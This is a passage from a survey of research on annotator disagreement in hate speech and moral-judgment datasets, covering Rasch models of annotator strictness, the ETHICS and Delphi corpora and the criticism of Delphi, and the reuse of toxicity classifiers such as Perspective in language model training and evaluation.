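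The higher people scored for racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Those who believed that hate speech does harm found the posts more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings (the square of the correlation).

The relationship was reversed for posts in African American English, which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to call racist. But the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and also as more offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated these posts in either study. Hiring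 more Black annotators may therefore do little by itself to correct dialect bias.

A separate questionnaire predicted annotators' ratings, at least for anti-Black posts, which suggests that some of their disagreement was systematic and not just the result of carelessness. Any project that records who gave each label can repeat this test, including one that asks people to compare chatbot answers. The computer scientists who ran the study borrowed its scales from psychology, though mostly from research on prejudice and personality rather than moral judgment.

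Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tried to break the label "hate speech" into separate judgments. They collected 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers and had experts write 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." After 170 annotators had used the statements to rate posts, Sang and Stanton cut the list to 13 statements in five groups, including violence, fear of a group and moral violation. They define moral violation as breaking standards such as "fairness, respect, care, and sanctity", which is close to a list of moral foundations, but the statements in that group are about bigotry, intolerance and lack of respect.

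Sang and Stanton conclude that age and personality substantially influence how people label hate speech, but their evidence is weak. The annotators rated only two posts, one of them harmless, and only 27 of the 170 were outside the youngest age group, 18 to 33. Older and younger annotators connected the statements to the underlying judgments in similar ways and gave similar baseline answers. They differed significantly only in the unexplained variation in their answers. One group may have answered less predictably, but this doesn't show that it saw more hate or held different beliefs about it.

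### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Annotators' beliefs can affect their labels only as far as the instructions allow. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a fixed rule. They recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK, randomly split them into three groups of 20, and had every group label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data.

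| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tweets. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between the three groups, since they all labelled the same tweets.

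The people given the short definition had to decide whether each tweet met it, yet they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal feelings, and they disagreed about much the same tweets. They had probably fallen back on their own opinions. Davidson and colleagues gave their workers a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, and Röttger and colleagues place that dataset in neither category. Its "hate speech" label probably mixes a rule with the opinions of whoever read the tweet. The moral foundations tweets are also in between, because their annotators had a guide and repeated training but were told not to let rules of thumb override their judgment.

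The instructions given to annotators therefore determine what a label means, so two datasets can use the same word for different things. A high kappa may show only that annotators applied the same rule, even if the rule was a bad one.

A company that moderates posts has good reason to use a single rule, because each post either stays up or comes down and users can reasonably expect similar posts to be treated the same way. Facebook's moderators worked from guidelines that ran to 300 pages, according to a 2021 leak, and a classifier meant to enforce such a policy needs labels that follow it. Röttger and colleagues add that people can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder with a mixture of unstated opinions. A single rule also makes disagreement useful for quality control, since it means that an annotator has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A company that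 surveyed annotators' opinions instead would still need a rule for whether to remove a post that, say, 40% of them found hateful.

But a rule can be both consistent and unfair. Annotators told to flag every post that contains a slur would agree almost perfectly, and they would flag many friendly posts in African American English. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the guidelines may disregard minority views, and that no guidelines cover every case. A company can reduce the first risk by surveying people before it writes the rule, then collecting a second set of labels that apply the rule. A company that needs one enforceable rule has a good reason to train its classifier on consistent labels, but that doesn't justify hiding how much people disagreed about what the rule should be.

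### Estimating how strict an annotator is

Even with the same instructions, some annotators need more convincing than others before they call a comment hateful. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, estimated this difference instead of trying to train it away. Rasch models come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. In an exam, a candidate's mark depends on their ability, but also on how hard the questions are and how strict the examiner is. A Rasch model estimates each of these separately, and the team applied the same idea to comments, questions and annotators:

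1. They replaced the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten graded questions. These covered, for example, how disrespectful or insulting a comment is and whether it supports violence or genocide.
2. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, aiming for a range from genocidal to supportive. They selected more of the comments likely to be useful, but gave every comment some chance of selection whatever words it contained.
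3. They gave each of 11,143 crowd workers 20 of these comments and six from a shared reference set. Because the assignments overlapped, the team could compare workers who had never read the same ordinary comment.
4. They fitted a statistical model to all the answers at once, which produced a hatefulness score for each comment and a strictness score for each worker.
5. They trained a language model to predict the answers to the ten questions from a comment's text and the worker's strictness, and converted the predictions into a hatefulness score.

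The statistical model in the fourth step uses this equation:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer *k*, and *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high answer on this question, α is the annotator's strictness, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up from the milder answer to answer *k*. A strict annotator is less likely to choose the more hateful answer, just as a strict examiner is less likely to give high marks.

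Suppose the question is whether a comment is insulting, and the only answers are yes and no. The comment's hatefulness is 1, the question's difficulty is 0.5 and τ is 0.

| Annotator | Strictness (α) | 1 − 0.5 − α | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.5 | −1 | 27% |
| Lenient | −1 | 1.5 | 82% |

The most likely result is a "no" from the strict annotator and a "yes" from the lenient one. Majority vote would produce a tie, and kappa would count the pair as a disagreement. In the Rasch model, neither annotator has made a mistake. The comment's hatefulness is 1, which is above −0.5, where the lenient annotator becomes more likely than not to say yes, but below 2, where the strict annotator does.

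The researchers estimate each worker's strictness from their answers. If a worker says "no" to reference comments that most others find insulting, the model gives that worker a high strictness score. A later "yes" from that worker then raises a comment's score more than a "yes" from a lenient worker would.

If strictness is a real trait, a score estimated from half of a worker's answers should help predict the other half. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the strictness scores, so the estimated differences between workers are mostly real rather than estimation error. They conclude that annotators don't have to agree, as long as each is consistent. Agreement can even be misleading, because several annotators may share the same bias.

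The equation gives each annotator a single strictness score covering every kind of comment, which is too simple if Sap and colleagues are right about annotators' beliefs. Someone who excuses anti-Black posts but objects to African American English is lenient about one and strict about the other, and a single score would average the two. Kennedy and colleagues also removed workers whose answers seemed poor, partly by checking how well those answers fitted the model, so they may have excluded some people with consistent but unusual views. Strictness probably explains only part of the disagreement between annotators, since Ren and colleagues' full model of the moral foundations tweets did better than the version that captured only how readily each annotator used each label.

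The Bradley-Terry equation for reward models is similar. The log odds that someone prefers answer A to answer B equal the difference between the answers' scores. If an annotator is equally strict about both answers, the strictness cancels out:

(θ_A − α) − (θ_B − α) = θ_A − θ_B

Developers who ask for comparisons instead of ratings therefore avoid this problem without estimating anyone's strictness. But comparisons still reflect disagreement over values, since one annotator may prefer the more candid of two answers and another the kinder one.

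### Predicting disagreement with language models

Studying disagreement among annotators usually requires several labels per text, which is expensive. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict the disagreement instead. They gave models a text and the original annotation guidelines, and asked what share of annotators would say yes. The texts came from datasets on hate speech, emotions and people's preferences between chatbot answers.

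Ni and colleagues compared models trained with RLHF against reasoning models, which had also been trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. On texts that annotators disagreed about, the reasoning models did better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The gap was small for hate speech, where the reasoning models' predictions were off by about 22 percentage points on average, against 21 for RLHF models prompted to reason step by step. Every model tested on these posts did worse than answering "50%" every time, which would have been off by less than 17 points because the researchers had selected posts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

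On a random sample of hate speech posts, where annotators often agreed, a small model fine-tuned on human labels predicted which posts would divide people better than any prompted model did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

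Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 texts. In 85% of cases the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered annotators' different backgrounds. The reasoning model treated a question about people's opinions as a prescriptive task.

Ni and colleagues' work also connects moral psychology to alignment data, through both its methods and the people involved. The researchers took their measure of how well a model predicts disagreement from Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, followed that group's choice of hate speech and emotion datasets, and then applied the measure to chatbot preferences. Davani had co-written a study of hate speech classifiers with Morteza Dehghani, one of the psychologists behind the moral foundations tweets. This connection concerns how researchers test models rather than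 how developers train them.

Even an accurate prediction that 40% of annotators will call a post hateful doesn't explain why they disagree. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for such disagreement. A text is ambiguous if it lacks information that readers need. For example, they may not know whether a reclaimed slur came from a member of the group or from an outsider. A text is "polyphonic" if its meaning is clear but people can still reasonably judge it differently. The paper's example is "I hate boomers", because people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers had paid little attention to this distinction.

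The earlier experiments seem to include both ambiguous and polyphonic posts. Workers judged tweets in African American English differently when given a hint about the author, which suggests that some of the tweets were ambiguous. The anti-Black posts mostly had a clear meaning, but people's ratings still varied with their beliefs. A moderator can often resolve an ambiguous post by finding out who wrote it and to whom. More context won't settle disagreement over a polyphonic post, so the platform has to choose which view to enforce.

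## Crowdsourced ethics corpora and the Delphi dispute

Annotators for the moral foundations and hate speech datasets judged what people had written. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams instead asked people about conduct, such as whether an action was wrong or which of two outcomes was better. An ethics corpus pairs descriptions of situations with such judgments. A program trained on one predicts moral judgments, which is closer to what a chatbot does when a user asks whether to lie to a friend.

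### Five collections of moral judgments

| Corpus | Source of the items | Who judged, and the question | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (2018) | Crash dilemmas from a website | Visitors to the site: what should the self-driving car do? | About 40 million decisions | Stay on course and hit the pedestrians, or swerve and kill the passengers |
| Social Chemistry 101 (2020) | Two Reddit forums, the advice column *Dear Abby* and a set of short stories | 137 crowd workers: what rule of thumb applies here? | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations | Running the blender at 5am: "it's rude" |
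| ETHICS (2020) | Crowd workers' own scenarios, plus Reddit posts | Crowd workers in the US, Canada and Britain, and Reddit voters: a different question for each of five tasks | Over 130,000 examples | Eric holds the lift for a running man: "polite" fits, "rude" doesn't |
| Moral Stories (2020) | Rules from Social Chemistry | Crowd workers, nearly all in the US: how could someone pursue this goal morally, and how immorally? | 12,000 stories | Frustrated after failing a test, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags |
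| Scruples (2021) | The Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?* | Forum members: who was in the wrong? Crowd workers: which of two actions is less ethical? | 32,000 anecdotes | A personal quarrel, told by one of the people in it |

Edmond Awad and colleagues ran the Moral Machine, a website where visitors from 233 countries and territories decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The dilemmas varied nine features, including how many people were at risk, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. As in a psychology experiment, this let the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced people's choices, and they reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. The visitors were volunteers, though, and most were men in their twenties or thirties.

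For Social Chemistry 101, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues asked crowd workers to write rules of thumb about everyday situations. Each rule combines an action with a judgment of it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi largely from this material. Their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), notes that each rule also has twelve attributes, including its moral foundations, its legality and the cultural pressure behind it.

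Scruples takes its anecdotes from the forum that Nguyen and colleagues later analysed with Mformer. In one typical post, the writer had laughed on hearing that an abusive grandmother had died, and asked whether that was wrong. Each item in Moral Stories starts from a Social Chemistry rule, and a worker wrote a story in which a character could pursue the same goal by following the rule or by breaking it. The labels come from these instructions, so whichever action the worker wrote as immoral counts as bad.

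The Moral Machine drew on psychology for its experimental design, and Social Chemistry drew on it for its moral foundations labels. Moral Stories is linked to psychology only indirectly, through Social Chemistry. ETHICS drew on philosophy. Scruples took its verdicts from votes on the forum *Am I the Asshole?* rather than from any theory. The same forum also supplied material for Social Chemistry, ETHICS and Moral Stories, so a model trained on several of these corpora learns that forum's customs repeatedly.

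### How ETHICS dealt with contested cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested whether language models could predict basic moral judgments. It included a task for each of four ideas in moral philosophy and a fifth for everyday intuitions.

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying what they deserve? | A claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" |
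| Virtue | Does this trait fit the character's behaviour? | "Polite", for holding the lift |
| Deontology | Is this excuse, or this duty, reasonable? | Refusing to walk a dog that had a walk half an hour ago |
| Utilitarianism | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it? | Biting into a sour apple, or into a capsule of laundry detergent |
| Commonsense morality | Should the narrator clearly not have done this? | "I broke into a building" |

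The tasks measure less than their names suggest. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being for everyone, but the utilitarianism task tests only whether a model can judge how pleasant a situation is for one person. A model could answer every item correctly without weighing one person's interests against another's.

To train a model on these pairs, Hendrycks and colleagues had it give each scenario a score *U* and minimised

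loss = −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂))

where *s*₁ is the scenario people found more pleasant and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred scenario's score rises above the other's. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula. Hendrycks and colleagues credit a 2005 paper on ranking. They also knew of the 2017 work on robots and video games, which they cite as an example of learning preferences for narrow tasks. The resemblance therefore points to a common source in machine learning. Psychology has a minor place in their paper, which suggests that Haidt's research on moral emotions may be important for future work.

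The team wanted clear-cut cases, so it removed disagreement at several stages. It avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the team discarded those with low agreement. It kept Reddit posts only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed, and it removed highly political or sexual posts.

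Dropping contested items makes sense because a test of basic knowledge needs an answer key, and a question that divides reasonable people makes a poor exam item. But the high agreement then reflects how the team chose the items more than how far people agree on morality. Annotators in India, for example, matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels. This is weak evidence of shared values across cultures, because the team had already filtered the items for consensus among English speakers in three Western countries.

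Hendrycks and colleagues put about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts in a separate set to test whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish them from clear-cut ones. The best of three models had an AUC of 0.69, and the other two scored below 0.6, not far above chance. The models had learned to predict verdicts without learning much about which verdicts people dispute. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 found that evaluations of moral competence still focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully selected scenarios.

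### How labels became moral judgments in Norm Bank

A group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi. In October 2021 the group put it online, where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million entries.

| Source | Entries in Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 |
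| Scruples (comparisons of two actions) | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 |
| ETHICS (short commonsense scenarios only) | 20,948 |

These 1.7 million entries represent far fewer human judgments. The 12,000 moral stories produced 144,000 entries because each story supplied two actions, and each action appears in six versions, as a statement or a question and with more or less context. Jiang and colleagues also reversed the rules from Social Chemistry, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to accept the first and reject the second.

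Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a hate speech dataset, by having crowd workers label social media posts as offensive, lewd or prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues rewrote each post as the act of saying or posting it, and labelled the act bad if workers had found the post offensive or lewd, and good otherwise. For example, posting "guys, I beat cancer patients" is labelled "It's bad". They included this data to reduce racist and sexist verdicts, but their relabelling also turned judgments about how a post comes across into judgments about whether someone acted wrongly.

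The original labels also record whether the writer belonged to the group the post was about, but the conversion to moral verdicts used only offensiveness and lewdness. Sap and colleagues had shown in an experiment on African American English that workers judge the same tweet differently when they consider who wrote it. If workers misread a friendly post as offensive, Delphi would learn that posting it was wrong. The corpus supplied less than 2% of Norm Bank, so its overall effect may have been small, but its use is a documented case of hate speech labels becoming moral training data.

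Jiang and colleagues took the action, the situation and the judgment from each Social Chemistry rule, but not the moral foundations labels. Delphi therefore learned only whether people approved of an action, without the psychological theory that had helped to organise the corpus.

An experiment on story writing also used the foundations. A small language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, Delphi scored them, and the program kept one that scored well. Crowd workers then rated the finished stories for care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and stories chosen with Delphi did best on all four. The rating form left out authority, and it measured sanctity, another name for purity, by asking whether the main character was "noble", "honest" or "decent". Workers answering that question were rating general good character rather than sanctity. A character who returns a lost wallet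 would fit the description, even if nothing in the story concerned contamination or the sacred.

### What the 92.8% measured

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi predicted the correct judgment for 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The two figures come from different measures. For Delphi, three crowd workers decided by majority whether each answer was plausible. For GPT-3, the researchers automatically compared its answers with the labels in Norm Bank, and they gave GPT-3 no examples to learn from. Averaging the results for open questions and yes/no questions gives a fairer comparison.

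| Model | Automatic match with the labels | Answers that people found plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 75.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% | Not tested |

Delphi was well ahead of GPT-3 on both measures, but the gap was 10 points rather than 33 when people rated the answers and GPT-3 had 30 examples. The automatic score also treats "good" and "up to you" as the same answer. When "good", "bad" and "up to you" were counted as separate answers, Delphi matched the label 80.4% of the time.

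The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, adds two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training and alignment don't fully equip a model to predict human moral judgments. They may be right, but Delphi had trained on over a million entries from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 had to guess the dataset's conventions, such as labeling it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and models have improved enormously since, so its score is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

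### Small changes in wording

Delphi could take context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time and GPT-3 was right at best 75.4% of the time.

Other changes exposed odd gaps, many of which Jiang and colleagues report themselves:

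- Practising the drums was okay at 12:00pm and 12:15pm, but rude at 12:30pm.
- Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" was okay.
- Performing genocide was wrong, but became okay "if it creates jobs".
- Telling someone to "break a leg" was rude.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes similar results with sums of money. Delphi judged that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in 2020, when a model trained on their pleasantness task scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. Both programs had learned which phrases tend to go with approval but could not reliably weigh the details.

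The team also tested whether Delphi's judgments about rights were the same for every social group. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these sentences, most often when they concerned people of low social status or people from regions in conflict. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the figure dropped to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have accurately reflected that many people are denied these rights in practice.

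Visitors to the website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts out of Delphi and posted them on social media. Within days the developers added a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards they made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything. People had submitted over four million queries by the time Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in 2022.

### The objection that a verdict is normative

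Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that produces new ones is normative whatever its makers intend. A description of public opinion reports which people hold which views, but Delphi outputs verdicts on situations that none of its annotators has judged.

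The critics add that averaging makes the problem worse. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because no measurement can check a moral answer. They also point out that a majority may be prejudiced, as in some parts of Europe where most people are hostile towards Roma people. Societies have overcome such views through argument and dissent, which an average does not allow.

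Talat and colleagues also object to the data. Most annotators were white Americans in the original datasets that report who the annotators were. Of the Social Chemistry workers, for example, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Jiang and colleagues had described their data as diverse, but Talat and colleagues found no evidence that the annotators held diverse moral views. Norm Bank also mixes moral judgments with other kinds. Drinking coffee is a religious matter for a Mormon and a medical one for a pregnant woman, yet Delphi answered "you shouldn't" in both cases.

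Finally, Talat and colleagues ask who is responsible for a verdict. Crowd workers can defend their own judgments, but they have no control over how a program uses them. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), extends the criticism from Delphi to the task itself. In their view, greater accuracy would not help, because people would still have no way to contest the result. They would rather treat AI like a car, where a seat belt makes people safer even though the car does not understand ethics.

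### The reply, and how well it works

In their 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey reports what most people in a country believe, and nobody accuses its researchers of endorsing those beliefs. Jiang and colleagues argued that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, and that treating them as guidance would require a further argument, which they did not make. They also warned against using Delphi to make real decisions.

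The comparison overlooks that a survey reports who was asked and how many gave each answer, while Delphi's website returned "It's wrong" without either. The objection would have been much weaker if the website had returned "about 80% of American crowd workers would call this wrong", because users could have seen whose opinion it was and how many people disagreed.

Talat and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that providing moral judgments is normative regardless of context. A psychologist who used Delphi only to estimate public opinion would be using it descriptively. But Jiang and colleagues used it partly for normative purposes. They used Delphi to choose stories that were more moral, and they counted any disagreement with the human rights statements as bias, whatever the annotators believed. They acknowledge that the human rights test applies a prescriptive standard.

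The revised paper compares averaging moral judgments to averaging guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, an image similar to Galton's ox. If objective moral truths exist, combining many judgments might approach them, just as the average guess comes close to the number of marbles. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not a prejudice that most annotators share, as Jiang and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the paper. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments and in 1971 added that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. Even the 1951 proposal counted only the considered judgments of competent people, a stricter standard than a crowd worker's qualification test.

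Talat and colleagues had also argued that a model can't draw on conflicting judgments and still produce a coherent ethics. The reply to this argument is stronger. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so disagreement in the data is not an obstacle in itself. But Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way these philosophers require, as Jiang and colleagues admit.

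Jiang and colleagues largely concede the criticism of who their annotators were. The 2025 version of their paper describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of "US participants" and attributes the data mainly to educated, white crowd workers. Recruiting a wider range of people would help but might not be enough, since hate speech ratings in a study by Sap and colleagues varied with annotators' beliefs. Sap, who knew how to measure those beliefs, was also on the Delphi team. The team nevertheless collected no background information from the crowd workers who rated Delphi's answers, because they considered it outside the scope of their study.

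### From one verdict to several values

Talat and colleagues had complained that the Delphi paper represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists. The 2022 revision added a philosopher, Regina Rini, as an author, and the 2025 version added Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist who studies moral judgment. The 2025 version also uses moral psychology to defend the mixture of judgments in Norm Bank, citing researchers who argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. That argument may justify including judgments about rudeness, but it doesn't explain why Norm Bank includes judgments about soy milk.

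Delphi+ was one of the team's two attempts to correct Delphi. The team selected 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked at least three people to check each of Delphi's answers. When the checkers disagreed, the team kept their conflicting answers in the training data instead of taking a majority vote. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi.

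The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, splits a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and runs Delphi on each part. It also applies ten explicit moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program then searches for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions among these judgments. In this example, the positive judgment of "achieve a greater good" conflicts with so many negative ones that the program discards it. The system did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally extreme queries and 2% worse on Norm Bank. Anyone can inspect the chain of judgments and object to a particular rule, which partly answers the complaint that Delphi's verdicts were impossible to contest.

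Much of the same group then moved away from single verdicts. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Taylor Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues took 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi and collected 218,000 values, rights and duties that might bear on them. They used these to train Kaleido, a model that lists the considerations relevant to a situation and predicts whether each supports or opposes the action. For example, when someone lies to a friend to protect their feelings, honesty counts against the lie and friendship may count in its favour. The user has to decide how to resolve the conflict.

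This is an early example of pluralistic alignment. It represents more values than Delphi did, and it answers part of the objection to Delphi because a list of considerations leaves room for argument. But it relies less on people to supply those values. GPT-4 wrote the considerations, and human annotators checked a sample and judged 91% of it to be of good quality. Checking a list is easier than writing one, and people may not notice when a value they have never thought about is missing.

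### A cognitive model of Moral Machine choices

Delphi learned to predict verdicts without any theory of how people reach them. Some psychologists and cognitive scientists instead start with a hypothesis about how people weigh a decision, then estimate the weights from people's choices. *Add values and stir*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the example of the weight placed on saving children over everyone else. It lists Delphi separately, under supervised learning.

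Richard Kim, Awad and colleagues applied the idea to the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). Their model gives each outcome a value *U*, which adds up the weights of features such as being human or being young. The probability that someone swerves is then

P(swerve) = σ(*U*(swerve) − *U*(stay))

Suppose someone gives every human life a weight of 1 and adds 0.5 for a child. If swerving saves two adults and staying on course saves one child, the values are 2 and 1.5, and the person has about a 62% chance of swerving. If the extra weight for a child is 1.5, the chance falls to about 38%.

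Most visitors answered too few dilemmas for anyone to estimate their weights precisely. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that a person's weights resemble those of their group but can differ. The estimate for each person starts near the group's average and moves towards their own pattern as they answer more dilemmas. The model represents disagreement as differences between people's weights, so it doesn't need a majority vote. Its weights are also named, so a critic can see that it gives children a high weight and object, which is impossible with the millions of unnamed numbers inside a neural network.

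The method requires someone to choose the features in advance, and features that describe a car crash are of little use for judging a lie or a loud blender. Delphi could respond to almost any sentence because nobody had to specify which features mattered.

There is little sign that Kim and colleagues' model influenced how developers train language models. Norm Bank contains no Moral Machine data, and Jiang and colleagues cite the Moral Machine only as part of the debate over whether to teach machines morality. The model's equation resembles the one behind reward models, but that form was already common in statistics. Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's choices, without the separate weights for each person that made Kim and colleagues' model useful. The closest link is Levine, who built models of moral judgment with Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of Kim's co-authors, before joining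 the Delphi team and co-writing *Value Kaleidoscope*.

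## Where the older datasets and classifiers were reused in language model development

Companies that build chatbots need examples of good and bad behaviour, and older research on ethics and hate speech has already produced many. Developers often name the datasets and classifiers they used, so readers can check this research's influence directly.

### ETHICS in Anthropic's early experiments

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared two ways of teaching a model good behaviour. The first, imitation learning, trains the model only on good examples. The second trains a reward model, which they called a preference model, on pairs of better and worse examples. They ran the comparison on nine datasets, including all five ETHICS tasks.

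Preference models did much better on the utilitarianism task, which ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are, and on the two other datasets with graded quality. On the other four ETHICS tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, the two methods performed about equally. Preference models also needed fewer examples of a new task if they had first trained on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

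Askell and colleagues did reuse the ETHICS data, but its moral content was almost incidental. In the second experiment, they averaged the ETHICS scores with scores for judging summaries and completing sentences to find out which training method worked best. ETHICS was a convenient source of labelled examples for that comparison. Their results don't show that any released assistant learned from it.

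### Perspective and RealToxicityPrompts

Toxicity classifiers were reused much more widely. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after working with Wikimedia on Wulczyn and colleagues' labelled Wikipedia comments. Perspective is free and gives any short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training text in 29.

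Many evaluations combine Perspective with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings that Samuel Gehman, Maarten Sap and colleagues took from web pages and published in 2020. A language model continues each opening, usually 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI used the Perspective classifier to evaluate models but not to train them. It gave three models 1,729 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with and without an instruction to be respectful, and had both Perspective and human labellers rate the toxicity of the results. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 on both measures, but only with the instruction. When the models were told to be toxic, Perspective rated InstructGPT much more toxic than GPT-3.

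Askell and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts, but scored the results with an open-source detector, apparently Detoxify. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so a researcher who switches to it from Perspective still relies on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Scores from different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

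### How a score becomes a filter or a reward

Developers can use a toxicity score to filter the training text:

1. A classifier scores every document.
2. Developers choose a threshold and delete the documents that score above it.
3. The language model learns from whatever is left.

They can also use the score as a reward, with the classifier taking the place of a reward model. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), an experiment on detoxifying language models, Perspective gave each text *y* that the model wrote a toxicity score *s*(*y*), and the reward signal was

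reward = 1 − *s*(*y*)

Either method can pass on a classifier's bias against a dialect. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson data wrongly flagged 46% of harmless text in African American English and 9% in white-aligned English. A filter with the same error rates would keep 54 of every 100 harmless documents in African American English and 91 of every 100 in white-aligned English. If the two were equally common before filtering, the filtered data would contain about 40% less harmless text in African American English than in white-aligned English.

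Suppose the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score. If a sentence in African American English has a toxicity score of 0.4 and a paraphrase in white-aligned English has a score of 0.1, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, so training favours the paraphrase even though neither sentence would offend anyone.

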